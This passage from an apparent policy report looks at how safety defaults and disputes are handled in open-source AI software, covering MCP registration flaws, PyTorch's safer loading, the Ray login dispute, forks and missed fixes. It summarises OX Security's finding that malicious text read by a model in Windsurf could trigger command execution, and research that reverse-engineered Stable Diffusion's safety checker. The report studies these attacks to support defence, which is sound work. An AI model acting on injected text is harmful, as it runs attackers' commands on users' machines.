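MCP's own record is mixed. When the project introduced authorisation in March 2025, it relied on a method that lets client programs register with a server automatically. Many server developers implemented it incorrectly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of working servers with authorisation that found a flaw in this method in 96.6 per cent of those tested. By November the specification had moved to an alternative. Eight months is quick for a widely used protocol, which suggests that a small group can act fast. But the project kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would still work, which shows how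 little even a maintainer with full control of a project can do about servers that other people run. All of this happened before the donation, so the foundation was not responsible for it.

Much of the disagreement is about what makes authority acceptable. Bucknall and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on the European Union. "Input legitimacy" depends on whether the people affected have a say, "output legitimacy" on whether decisions serve their interests, and "throughput legitimacy" on the decision-making process, including whether leaders have to answer for what they decide. The argument about faster fixes concerns output legitimacy, which Bucknall and colleagues don't try to assess. They criticise input and throughput legitimacy. MCP's leaders may well have made good security decisions so far, and there may well be little anyone could do if they stopped. That lack of recourse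 seems more important for a protocol that businesses may depend on for decades, since the founders' successors may not share their good judgement.

### Why companies give projects away

Companies sometimes hand successful projects to foundations with their competitors on the board. Cailean Osborne, who worked with Linåker, studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation and found a mixture of social, economic and technical motives. Companies often gave up sole control to achieve other goals, such as attracting outside contributors, sharing development costs and influencing industry standards.

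MCP fits this pattern. The announcement of its donation included the phrase "vendor-neutrality and long-term independence", and a rival has good reason to want both before building on a standard that Anthropic invented. In January 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released a joint extension that lets tools show interactive screens inside a chat, and Nalley credits the neutral foundation with making that possible. The foundation can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, when Anthropic still owned it.

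Bucknall and colleagues quote a less flattering account from earlier research, in which some companies use openness to entrench their position, setting the standard while volunteers do part of the work for free. Both accounts can be true, since a company can want help with its software and also want to shape the market. In either case, safety work is most likely to get done when it helps adoption, and a check that mainly slows people down gets less support.

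Safetensors, the file format that can't run hidden code, had the advantage of safety as its selling point. Hugging Face gave it to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. In the PyTorch Foundation's announcement (2026), one of the format's maintainers and Hugging Face's head of open source predicted that the move would "solidify its security guarantees" and bring the format more exposure. They also called the move a step towards using a safe format by default everywhere.

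Most foundations look after safety components as small parts of larger projects, but ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit whose projects are themselves safeguards. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with backing from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. It publishes free tools for online platforms to find and review harmful material. One of them, Osprey, started as Discord's system for investigating abuse. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check content against a policy the user writes.

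ROOST spends its whole budget on safety, so it doesn't have to persuade its members to set aside a share for it. But all of its tools depend on sponsors staying interested. If the sponsors left, small platforms that couldn't afford their own safety engineers would be running filters that nobody updates. ROOST also can't make anyone turn on a filter, just as Meta can't make anyone turn on Llama Guard.

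### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face kept its other main libraries. In September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. If the deal goes through, one owner will control everything that a foundation would otherwise share out, including the salaries of the people who approve changes.

Nvidia doesn't name any libraries in its announcement, but Transformers and Diffusers belong to Hugging Face, so they should come with the company. They matter to safety because so much other software depends on them to define and load models. A weaker default in Transformers could spread well beyond Hugging Face's customers. Hugging Face's website, the Hub, also comes with the company, as does the power to decide what the site hosts.

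The position of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, is less clear-cut. Its creator, Georgi Gerganov, and his team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. The title of Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) implies that the project itself moved, but the text describes people taking jobs and continuing to maintain it full time. So Nvidia would at least become the employer of llama.cpp's leading maintainers, and could influence the project through their workloads and priorities even if it never overruled them on a piece of code.

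Hugging Face donated Safetensors to the foundation five months before the sale, so under the foundation's rules, buying Hugging Face doesn't give Nvidia control of the project. But Nvidia does get the Hugging Face staff who developed and maintained the format, and it could move them to other work. The foundation would then have to find new maintainers for a format that much of the industry relies on to open models safely.

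Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". It says developers will be free to choose their models, frameworks, cloud services and chips, and won't need Nvidia hardware to build or publish there. Nvidia also says it can help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, but doesn't say how. The promises don't cover who will approve changes to the libraries or whether outsiders will have any say in their security settings. Hugging Face's employees already made the final decisions on both, so the formal position of outside contributors may hardly change, but those employees will now serve Nvidia's commercial interests.

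Fortune (2026) reports suspicions that Hugging Face already slightly favours Nvidia's hardware and that the purchase will strengthen this preference. The concern is mainly about competition, but such a preference could also create a safety problem without anyone intending it. If engineers test a protective feature thoroughly on Nvidia's chips and only lightly on others, people who use the other chips get a less reliable version of it.

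Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* that power in AI is now concentrated in companies that sell access to closed models, and that Nvidia's backing will help open ones compete. He may be right about the market for models, but the deal could still concentrate control over the software that runs them.

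Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. On 28 October 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Reuters, in a story NDTV published as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, cited two unnamed people and said the department might take no action. The department has also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. That purchase worried specialists who depend on the software, and Nvidia made a similar promise to keep it open.

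Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, and the two remain separate companies until then. Regulators sometimes make a buyer's promises binding conditions of a merger. But the questions Reuters describes are about competition, and conditions on chips and cloud services would still let Nvidia decide who reviews a security fix in Transformers.

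## How safety defaults are changed and disputes settled

Most people never change a default, so making one safer protects users who have never heard of the setting, but it can also break their programs. Suppose vLLM had always run a model's bundled code without requiring the user's permission, and its maintainers now wanted to require it. Companies whose models need that code would find that the models no longer loaded after the update, and they would complain the same day. Companies that the new default protected from a malicious model would notice nothing, so the maintainers would hear mostly from people who wanted the old behaviour back.

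Delay makes this worse, because more programs come to depend on the old behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues describe practical and economic obstacles to adding security late. A security check takes some computing time, and old and new software must keep working together during the switch. An organisation that switches early pays the full cost but may gain little until others follow. People who are used to a cheap, insecure version also resist paying more for a secure one, even if they would have paid that price had the cheap version never existed. In 2005, engineers published DNSSEC, which checks that answers from the internet's address directory are genuine, and adoption is still below 10 per cent.

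Different developers also build different layers of an open AI system, and each can say that protection belongs in another layer. A library's developers can expect the application to check its files, and the application's developers can expect a network administrator to keep strangers out. MCP's specification leaves part of the job to users, who "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". When the project opened a public catalogue of MCP servers, it put off scanning their source code. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can leave the online shop running a system to which nobody has added the needed protection.

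### PyTorch changes how it opens model files

For years, PyTorch's function for opening saved models, torch.load, would run code hidden in the file. By default, it used pickle, the format that Hugging Face designed Safetensors to replace. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki gives the example of an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who attacked training runs by planting malicious code in checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

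PyTorch already had a safer mode that loads plain weights and refuses to import or run anything outside a short list of approved classes and functions. In version 2.4, the developers began warning users that they planned to make this mode the default. In November 2024 they announced that they had merged the change into the nightly test builds and would release it to everyone else in version 2.6.

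Under PyTorch's rules, the core and module maintainers decide on changes that break older programs. The announcement came after the merge and asked users to report problems, so they could influence how the change worked but were too late to stop it.

Files of plain weights loaded as before. Files that stored a whole model object, which PyTorch already advised against, stopped loading. To load files with other kinds of data, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, users had to approve each extra class, and the error message included instructions. Anyone who trusted a file could restore the old behaviour for it with one setting. The developers also pointed users to a tool that finds where a program depends on the default. In its release notes, PyTorch called the change an important security improvement and warned that it would break compatibility.

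Some developers responded by turning the protection off. In *Fix*, gimdonghui (2025) did this in a copy of a text-to-speech project to make it work with version 2.6. The edit brought back the old risk for every file the program opens with that function. *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*, a patch in a large collection of software packages, restores the old setting in a tool for saving and reloading training data, with a note that the tool needs to adapt. Others moved to the safer mode, but slowly. *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* shows the developers of Microsoft's onnxruntime, a program for running models, still converting scripts in 2026.

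Three examples are too few to show how common either response was, but the change probably helped in the projects that opted out. Before version 2.6, a program could be unsafe because its author had never thought about the setting. Now someone has to write the unsafe choice into the code, where a reviewer or an automated scan can find it.

### MCP replaces a registration method

Before the shop's assistant can use another company's MCP server, that server has to identify the program. Developers usually register their programs by hand with each web service, but this would take too long for MCP, which has thousands of servers and many kinds of client. The March 2025 specification recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself on first contact and gives a return address. When a user approves the connection, the server sends a one-time code to that address, and the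 client exchanges the code for access to the user's account.

The weak point is the return address, where the server sends the code. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found servers that let anyone register any address. An attacker could register their own address and trick a user into approving the request, and the server would then send the code to the attacker. Some servers also accepted clients that had never registered, so a consent page could show a familiar application's name when a different program was requesting access.

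MCP's maintainers made a different method the preferred one in November 2025, before this study came out, and kept dynamic registration as a fallback. With the new method, a client identifies itself with the web address of a document that describes it, and the server looks up the details there.

The fallback limits how much the new method can improve security. The attackers Zhou and colleagues consider can send requests directly to a server without using an ordinary MCP client. Even if every legitimate client has switched to the new method, these attackers can keep using the old one on any server that accepts it, and only the server's operators can prevent this, by refusing the old method.

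The 96.6 per cent figure in the previous section comes from this study. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. Of these, 2,428 used OAuth, a standard way for people to give one program access to their account on another, and 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration. After the researchers removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, 119 remained, and 115 of them had a flaw in how they handled dynamic registration. Strict company access controls kept the researchers out of another 316, which may well be better protected. The figure therefore applies only to servers that use dynamic registration and that outsiders can test, and the share of all MCP servers with the flaw is unknown.

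All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the researchers confirmed 325 flaws by hand. A better registration method would leave many of them in place. For instance, 85.7 per cent of the servers had weaknesses in the protections for clients that run on users' own machines, such as a consent page that didn't show where the code would go.

About two in five of the 7,973 servers had no authentication, so the choice of registration method did not affect them. Most of the servers without authentication that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone who connected read more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

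### OX Security's complaint about local MCP servers

An MCP server can also run on the same machine as the AI application, which starts the server by running a command from its configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, an April 2026 advisory, warns that MCP's official software kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the configuration can therefore make the machine run any command.

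OX's researchers showed that attackers could sometimes do this. They ran commands on six live commercial platforms and got a test entry into nine of eleven catalogues of MCP servers. In Windsurf, a coding program, malicious text read by the AI model could trigger an attack without any action by the user. OX also cites 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. Those numbers are less informative, because one company's automated systems can download the same package thousands of times and the server figure is an upper estimate. OX counted about 7,000 servers that were open to the public.

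OX wanted Anthropic to fix the problem in the software kits. The same weakness kept appearing in different applications, and OX had made more than 30 separate disclosures to get individual projects to fix it. A change to the kits would protect every project that installed the update, even if its developers had never heard of the problem. OX also argued that Anthropic had created this supply chain and should take responsibility for it, particularly as it had just presented its Claude Mythos model as a way to help secure the world's software. OX has a commercial interest because it sells a product that detects the weakness, but that doesn't affect whether the attacks worked.

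flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that strongly criticises Anthropic, lists four fixes that OX proposed. The most ambitious was to have applications start only servers with a published manifest, a file describing what the server is and how to run it, instead of accepting any command. The kits could also block especially dangerous programs by default, or make developers switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous" mode before a command could include parts that change. Finally, catalogues could require manifests signed by developers whose identity someone had verified.

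Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour expected. According to OX and to Bucknall and colleagues, its position was that starting a local server means running a program, and that MCP relies on the configuration to name the right one. In Anthropic's view, a developer whose application lets strangers influence its configuration has to check what they enter. Anthropic also considered the existing way of starting servers a secure default.

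Some security specialists took a similar view. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO argued that starting a local server was no more dangerous than installing a package from npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. ARMO called for the same caution with both. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, considered the report worth reading but thought its technical finding was narrower than the headline suggested.

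Compatibility was another argument for leaving the protocol unchanged. Bucknall and colleagues point out that requiring manifests would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Each server's author would have had to publish a manifest, and each client's developer would have had to enforce the requirement.

Whether Anthropic's assumption holds depends on who can edit the configuration. On a personal laptop, that is normally the owner, who could run the same command anyway, so the assumption holds. It fails when a web service has a settings page that strangers can reach, or when a coding assistant can rewrite its own configuration after reading a malicious document. The application's developer knows which situation applies and the maintainers of a general software kit don't, which supports Anthropic's position. But when so many developers make the same mistake, the kit is probably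 too easy to misuse.

The "dangerous" mode looks like the best compromise among OX's proposals. It would make developers stop and think, and most server authors wouldn't have to publish anything new. Some developers would surely switch it on just to clear an error message, as some did with PyTorch.

OX lists Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, among the vulnerable applications. If, as Anthropic argues, an application's developer is responsible for checking the configuration, then Anthropic is responsible for checking it in Claude Code.

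Anthropic answered OX, although it had given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation four months earlier. The donation had left technical decisions with MCP's maintainers, so OX couldn't ask the foundation to order a fix. An update to MCP's security policy later made explicit that the project trusts client configurations and that application developers have to protect them. The maintainers had expressed a similar general view at the start of April, in a discussion that wasn't about OX's report. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) quotes Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft as saying that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges". She and her colleagues expected companies to add other controls around MCP, such as gateways and identity checks.

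Users got protection only where an application's own developers provided it. OX's advisory lists ten affected products. When OX published it, three had a patch, one had the status "Warning", and OX had reported the flaw to the developers of the other six. For everyone else, OX recommended keeping these services off the public internet and running them in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

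### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source program, maintained by the company Anyscale, that spreads large computing jobs, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. In 2023, anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over a network could run code on it by submitting a job, without logging in. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox discovered this that August. The problem was added to the public CVE catalogue in November.

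Anyscale replied two days later in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). The company said it had fixed four of the five reported problems but didn't regard the fifth, the missing login, as a vulnerability or even a bug. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so a person with access gains nothing extra by sending malicious code. Anyscale drew Ray's security boundary outside the cluster and told operators to keep untrusted machines away from it. The company had considered adding a login but worried that users would rely on it too much and neglect network security. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

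The worry about false confidence has some basis. Ray now has a login token, and Ray's guide warns that anyone listening on an unencrypted connection can read it. But an operator can both protect the network and require a login. Anyscale's position also relied on operators reading and following the documentation, and many evidently did not.

Wiz dates the first attacks to September 2023, before the flaw was public. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a continuing campaign it named ShadowRay. TechTarget reported Oligo's warning that attackers could reach organisations' sensitive data and hijack their computing power. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes later attacks that built a self-spreading botnet (a network of hijacked machines). It also gives a figure of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to attack, but this doesn't show how many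 attackers broke into.

The CVE catalogue recorded both sides. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the official entry from the non-profit that runs the catalogue, is tagged "disputed" and summarises Anyscale's position, but also includes a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a copy of the entry in another database, was still marked as disputed in October 2026.

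Authentication arrived in Ray almost two years after Anyscale promised it. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced a shared token that every machine and user in a cluster would have to present. Saglam calls the feature "opt-out", but users had to switch it on in that release, version 2.52. Saglam also mentions that Anyscale's own services already had this kind of protection. A company that already sells a login to paying customers has less reason to hurry to add one to the open-source version, though there is no evidence that Anyscale delayed on purpose.

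VulnCheck, a company that can issue CVE numbers, objected to the new default within a week by publishing a second entry, on 26 November 2025, about version 2.52 leaving authentication off. Six days later it withdrew the entry at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the page in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attributes the withdrawal to VulnCheck's failure to identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". The entry also conflicted with the 2023 one.

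Anyscale had said it would change the default eventually, but Ray's *Token Authentication* page still listed no authentication as the default in May 2026. Version 2.59 turned on authentication for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. If an operator starts a cluster by hand and hasn't created a token, Ray displays a warning and runs without authentication. According to Ray's development documentation, every cluster will require authentication from version 2.61. Every machine and client will then need the same token, and the developers tell operators to distribute it before upgrading. Changing the default in 2023 would have meant the same work for existing users, but there would probably have been fewer of them.

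### The ways a dispute can end

PyTorch's developers agreed that model loading needed to change, and MCP's maintainers agreed that client registration did. They had to decide how much disruption users would accept, and a warning period or a fallback could reduce it. The disputes over local MCP servers and Ray were harder to settle because the maintainers denied that they were at fault. Proof that attacks worked didn't settle these disputes, because the disagreement was over who should have prevented the attacks.

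| How a dispute ends | Who decides | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Everyone who takes part | A change with little resistance, often with the old behaviour still available |
| Veto | One person with the right to block | The existing default, whether safe or unsafe |
| Lead maintainer's ruling | One or two people | Whatever the lead decides, possibly very soon |
| Disputed CVE | Nobody | A public warning, but no new code |
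| Outside pressure | The maintainers, who give way | A safer default, sometimes after attacks |
| Fork | Whoever makes the copy | A different version, if they know about it and switch |

*SEP-932* (Soria Parra, 2025) lists the lack of a formal way to resolve disputes as one reason for creating MCP's governance rules. Under those rules, an outsider like OX can bring a complaint but has nobody to appeal to if the lead maintainers reject it.

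It is hard to tell how much outside pressure contributed to Ray's adding authentication. Anyscale promised the feature before Oligo reported the attacks, and in announcing it, Saglam cited the needs of shared and cloud-hosted clusters and did not mention the attacks. They may have led Anyscale to prioritize the work, but neither company post shows that they did.

A fork can also reverse a safety improvement, as the copied text-to-speech project did for its users. The person who made the copy didn't need to persuade PyTorch's maintainers or even raise the issue with them.

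### Whether a neutral body can overrule maintainers

No neutral body could order the maintainers to change their code in any of the four cases. The CVE Program comes closest to being a referee, but it can only decide what goes in the catalogue. In the Ray dispute, it kept the 2023 entry public despite Anyscale's objection, although the entry did not oblige Anyscale to do anything. A maintainer therefore can't remove a warning simply by disagreeing with it.

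The withdrawal of the second Ray entry suggests that maintainers also have some say in what counts as a vulnerability. If a product's developers state that it is safe only on a trusted network, a missing login may not count as a flaw. Duplication was also a reason for the withdrawal, so it isn't clear how much the security model mattered. But the same reasoning could help MCP, whose security policy now states that configurations are trusted. A researcher may therefore find it harder to get a CVE for the software kits themselves. All ten products in OX's table are third-party applications.

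The PyTorch Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation leave technical decisions to their projects, and companies with products to sell hold most of the seats on the foundations' boards. PyTorch's core maintainers can vote out their lead, but they aren't neutral either, because they belong to the project. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, a randomly selected committee can remove a leader. That committee is closer to neutral, but it can't rewrite a protocol. Governments can warn users, as CISA did with its severity score, and can legally require vulnerability reporting, but reporting a flaw doesn't by itself change a default.

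Companies that distribute open-source software can change its defaults for their own customers without the maintainers' agreement. Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source programs, automatically adds network isolation and encrypted connections to Ray clusters on its OpenShift AI platform. It has also begun offering this work to the Ray project, whose maintainers can accept or reject it.

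## What happens when someone forks the code

A developer who can't persuade a project's maintainers to make a change can copy the code and change the copy. If vLLM's maintainers refuse to let a model's bundled code run without permission, anyone with a fork can allow it the same day. A fork could also forbid this if the maintainers ever allowed it by default. Maintaining the fork is harder than making the first edit, because its owner now has to do the work that the original project's maintainers used to do.

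### What a fork takes and what it leaves behind

A fork starts as a copy of the project's files and history. Most projects record that history with Git, which stores it as a chain of commits, each a set of edits with its own identifier. The original and the fork share every commit made before the copy. After that, each adds its own commits and gets the other's only if someone merges them.

Most forks never develop separately, because programmers usually make one to prepare a pull request and then forget about it. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub, which had a total of 5.8 million forks. Only 3,820 of those forks had at least ten stars (a kind of bookmark), at least 100 commits of their own and some activity in the previous year.

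Robertson (2026), in *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*, compared seven well-known forks, including MariaDB, a fork of the MySQL database software. All seven kept the code, but none kept the name, the trademark or the main web domain. Robertson, who works for a company that hosts WordPress sites, thinks the best sign of how independent a fork is of the original project is its update channel, the server that installed copies check for new versions. ClassicPress split from WordPress in 2018 and still checks WordPress.org for plugin updates.

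The update channel matters for safety because it determines who gets a fix. Suppose the online shop moves to a fork of vLLM, and vLLM's maintainers then fix a serious flaw. Their release goes to vLLM's users, but the shop has to wait until the fork's owner merges the fix.

The fork may also have no reviewers. A copy of PyTorch would include the merge-rules file, but the people listed in it would still be working on the original project. The owner of a new fork can write and approve a change alone.

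Users and reviewers sometimes follow the fork. In 1997, developers unhappy with GCC, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, started a fork called EGCS. According to *Forks and Spoons* (danny, 2026), GCC's developers conceded after two years and made the fork the official GCC. It is unusual for a fork to replace the original this way. Robertson calls a fork "a right, not a remedy", because it lets people escape a decision without reversing it for anyone else.

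A fork can end up less safe than the original because its owner removes a safeguard, nobody merges later fixes, or the copied code was already unsafe. Researchers have measured missed fixes far more thoroughly than deliberate removal, though removal is the most obvious danger.

### Stable Diffusion's image checker

In August 2022 Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The company wrote in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that it hoped everyone would use the model in an "ethical, moral, and legal manner". The model came with a safety checker, which examined each finished picture and blacked out those it classed as explicit. The checker was an external safeguard, so the model made the same pictures whether or not the checker was running.

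The developers hadn't documented the checker, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the source code. It relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The checker compared the picture's list, x, with 17 stored lists, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which represented a forbidden concept. It blocked the picture if, for any concept i,

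(x · cᵢ) / (‖x‖ ‖cᵢ‖) > tᵢ

The left-hand side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when their directions differ. The threshold tᵢ sets how close a picture may come to that concept. If a picture resembled one of three other concepts, the checker lowered the thresholds, which made it stricter.

The code contained the 17 lists of numbers but not the words they represented. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all 17 referred to nudity or sexual content. The three further concepts were depictions of children. The checker did not screen for violence or gore. A company that built Stable Diffusion into a drawing app for children and relied on the checker to catch disturbing pictures would have had much less protection than it thought, and could not have learned this from any documentation.

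The people responsible for the checker said they hid the words to spare users from explicit language. Rando and colleagues considered this reason valid but insufficient. They wanted developers to document safety measures openly, keep a public list of known failures, and name a contact for people who find new ones. They also criticised the timing, because Stability AI went from a limited release for researchers to a full public release in 12 days and added the checker only three days before the public release, leaving outsiders little chance to study it first.

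Many people ran Stable Diffusion through Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which included the checker. Diffusers soon made it optional, so developers who didn't want it no longer needed a fork. A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum discussion for the fast.ai machine-learning course, reports that version 0.5.1 made the checker simpler to disable. The post also warns against doing this in anything open to the public, because it might breach the model's licence.

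The next versions of the model relied on the checker even less. When Stable Diffusion 2 came out in November 2022, patrickvonplaten (2022) edited the model's files in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* so that users would see no warning about the checker. Rando and colleagues credit a developer of the same name with adding the checker to Stable Diffusion's own code in August 2022. The checker had run by default in the first public release, but version 2.1 didn't specify one, so people who wanted it had to find and add it themselves. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* a user asked how to do this.

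Some owners of derivative models seem to have been slower to drop the safety checker. IlyaEfimov (2022), in *Delete safety_checker*, proposed deleting it from a popular derivative called waifu-diffusion, then closed the proposal. Nine days later, Arunn (2022) proposed the same deletion under the same title, and that proposal was still unmerged when the page was last saved. Both could already delete the checker from their own copies, so the proposals mattered only to people who downloaded the official version and used it unmodified.

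### What the developers of a deepfake tool thought they could prevent

Some developers never add a safeguard because they expect others to remove it. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of a project that makes video face-swapping software. The project's leaders publicly opposed using the software on people without their consent. They had discussed a filter to stop it from producing pornography and a watermark to identify its videos as fake, but decided against such restrictions.

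Many interviewees saw "no point" in restrictions, since anyone could read the code and, in one member's words, "just rip it out again". One leader expected a worse outcome, in which somebody would fork a filtered official version and users would move to a community with no ethical guidelines or moderators. Others objected on principle to controlling what people did on their own computers. Members also pointed out that a company running a face-swapping service on its own server could filter pictures effectively. The shop's payment provider has the same advantage.

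Another member thought a restriction would stop many people, because those making abusive videos mostly "just want the end result" and have little interest in how the software works. He expected only very good programmers to get past the restriction. That doesn't answer the leader's worry, because one good programmer can publish an unrestricted fork for everyone else to download.

Which of them was right depends on whether users would find the fork and could manage without the original community's help. The interviews can't show this because the project never tried a filter. Stable Diffusion is also an imperfect test, because people who disliked its checker could soon turn it off within the official library, without needing a fork.

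The leaders could still withhold their own help, which a fork couldn't copy. The software was difficult to use, so they refused to help anyone making pornography and banned people who asked. Users told Widder and colleagues that the developers were probably doing all they could. But the policy only worked on people who admitted what they were doing, and the leaders didn't always act on what they knew. One sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports and ignored those uses because the reports helped him improve the software.

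Widder and colleagues warn against generalising from a single project or from what people say about their own conduct. They also found that openness protected users by letting people check the project's code for hidden malicious programs. One member described a closed-source app, built on the same face-swapping method, whose author had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

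### Fixes that never reach the fork

A fork can become less safe without anybody changing it. If researchers find a flaw in the code it copied, the original project's maintainers fix only their own version. Until someone merges the fix into the fork, the fork has a "one-day vulnerability", a flaw that is publicly known and already fixed elsewhere. Attackers can read the published fix to learn where the flaw is.

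Suppose the original project publishes 12 security fixes a year and the fork's owner merges 60 per cent of them. The number missing after t years is

12 × (1 − 0.6) × t

This comes to 4.8 after one year and 9.6 after two, though the fork's owner may have made no unsafe edits in that time.

A fork that merges every fix, but late, also has gaps. The average number of fixes outstanding is the number published per day multiplied by the average delay in days. *Attack of the Clones* (2022), a study of cryptocurrencies that copied Bitcoin's code, tracked 11 of Bitcoin's security fixes and found that the copies' developers took an average of 237.8 days to apply a fix. If 12 fixes were published a year, a fork that slow would have 12 × 237.8 / 365, or about 8, outstanding on average. The median delay was only 16 days, so a minority of very long delays accounts for most of the average.

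Forks vary widely in how well they keep up with security fixes from the original project. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024) found that the developers of Neovim, a fork of the text editor Vim, had ported more than 76 per cent of Vim's security patches. The median delay was 37 days, and more than a quarter of the patches took over three months. *BlockScope* (2022) found that the developers of DigiByte, a Bitcoin fork, kept pace with Bitcoin, while about 80 per cent of Dash's patches took more than 800 days. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) also found critical flaws that some forks' developers addressed only tens of months after disclosure. None of these projects is an AI system, but anyone maintaining a fork of vLLM has to merge fixes in the same way.

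Forks miss fixes partly through neglect and partly because fixes can be hard to copy. Git can copy a single fix from one project to another, but it looks for the same lines of code in roughly the same place, and after a few years those lines may have moved or changed. *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (2025) reports that 59 per cent of the bug fixes tested from Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, failed to apply cleanly to LinkedIn's fork. For a fork of a program called DSpace, the figure was 94.3 per cent. When that happens, someone has to understand the fix and rewrite it by hand.

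Zhu and colleagues followed 33,767 changes from the time someone wrote them until the last participating fork adopted them. Waiting for forks to pull in the change took up 72.9 per cent of the total time, far more than waiting for reviewers. They also found 414 forks that had pulled in updates more than 1,000 times but were still, on average, over ten days behind. The typical change took about three days from start to finish, but this counts only changes that at least one fork adopted.

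A fork's owner may also never hear about the flaw. Vulnerability databases commonly record which of the original project's commits are affected. Commits made in the fork after the split have identifiers that aren't in the database, so a search finds nothing even if the flawed code is still there. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, avoided this problem by tracing shared history through Software Heritage, a large archive of public code. From 7,162 projects with known flaws, they found 2.2 million forks that might have inherited one. In 1.7 million of these, the latest version still lacked the recorded fix.

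Most of those forks are probably abandoned copies that nobody runs. A missing commit also doesn't prove that the flaw is present, since the fork's owner may have fixed it differently or deleted the affected code. Lefeuvre and colleagues therefore narrowed the search to serious flaws in popular, recently active forks. They read the code in 195 cases and confirmed that the fix was missing in 135. One fork accounted for 100 of the 195 cases, but leaving out that fork and one other lowered the share of correct detections only from 69 to 60 per cent. They didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

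The researchers then wrote to the forks' maintainers, who replied about 13 cases, confirming nine and rejecting four. Developers at Sony, which publishes a fork of the Linux kernel for its Xperia phones, fixed their fork within days. Most of the others who replied accepted that their fork was vulnerable but didn't have the people to fix it. Tools such as *MOVis* (2026) make missing fixes easier to find by showing them side by side with the fork's code, but someone still has to merge them.

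### Unsafe code that several projects shared

Developers also copy single files from one project into another without forking the project. In 2024 Oligo, which also reported the attacks on Ray, examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. The software's components exchanged messages over a network and opened them with pickle without checking who had sent them. As with PyTorch's old model files, anyone who sent a message could make the receiving computer run their code.

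Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes nearly identical weaknesses in vLLM and several other programs that run models for users. In SGLang, a competitor of vLLM, the vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both. Oligo named this pattern of copied weaknesses ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved.

| Software | What its developers did, according to Oligo |
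|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a safe data format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on each message's origin in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Acknowledged the problem but fixed it incompletely |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Left it unfixed |

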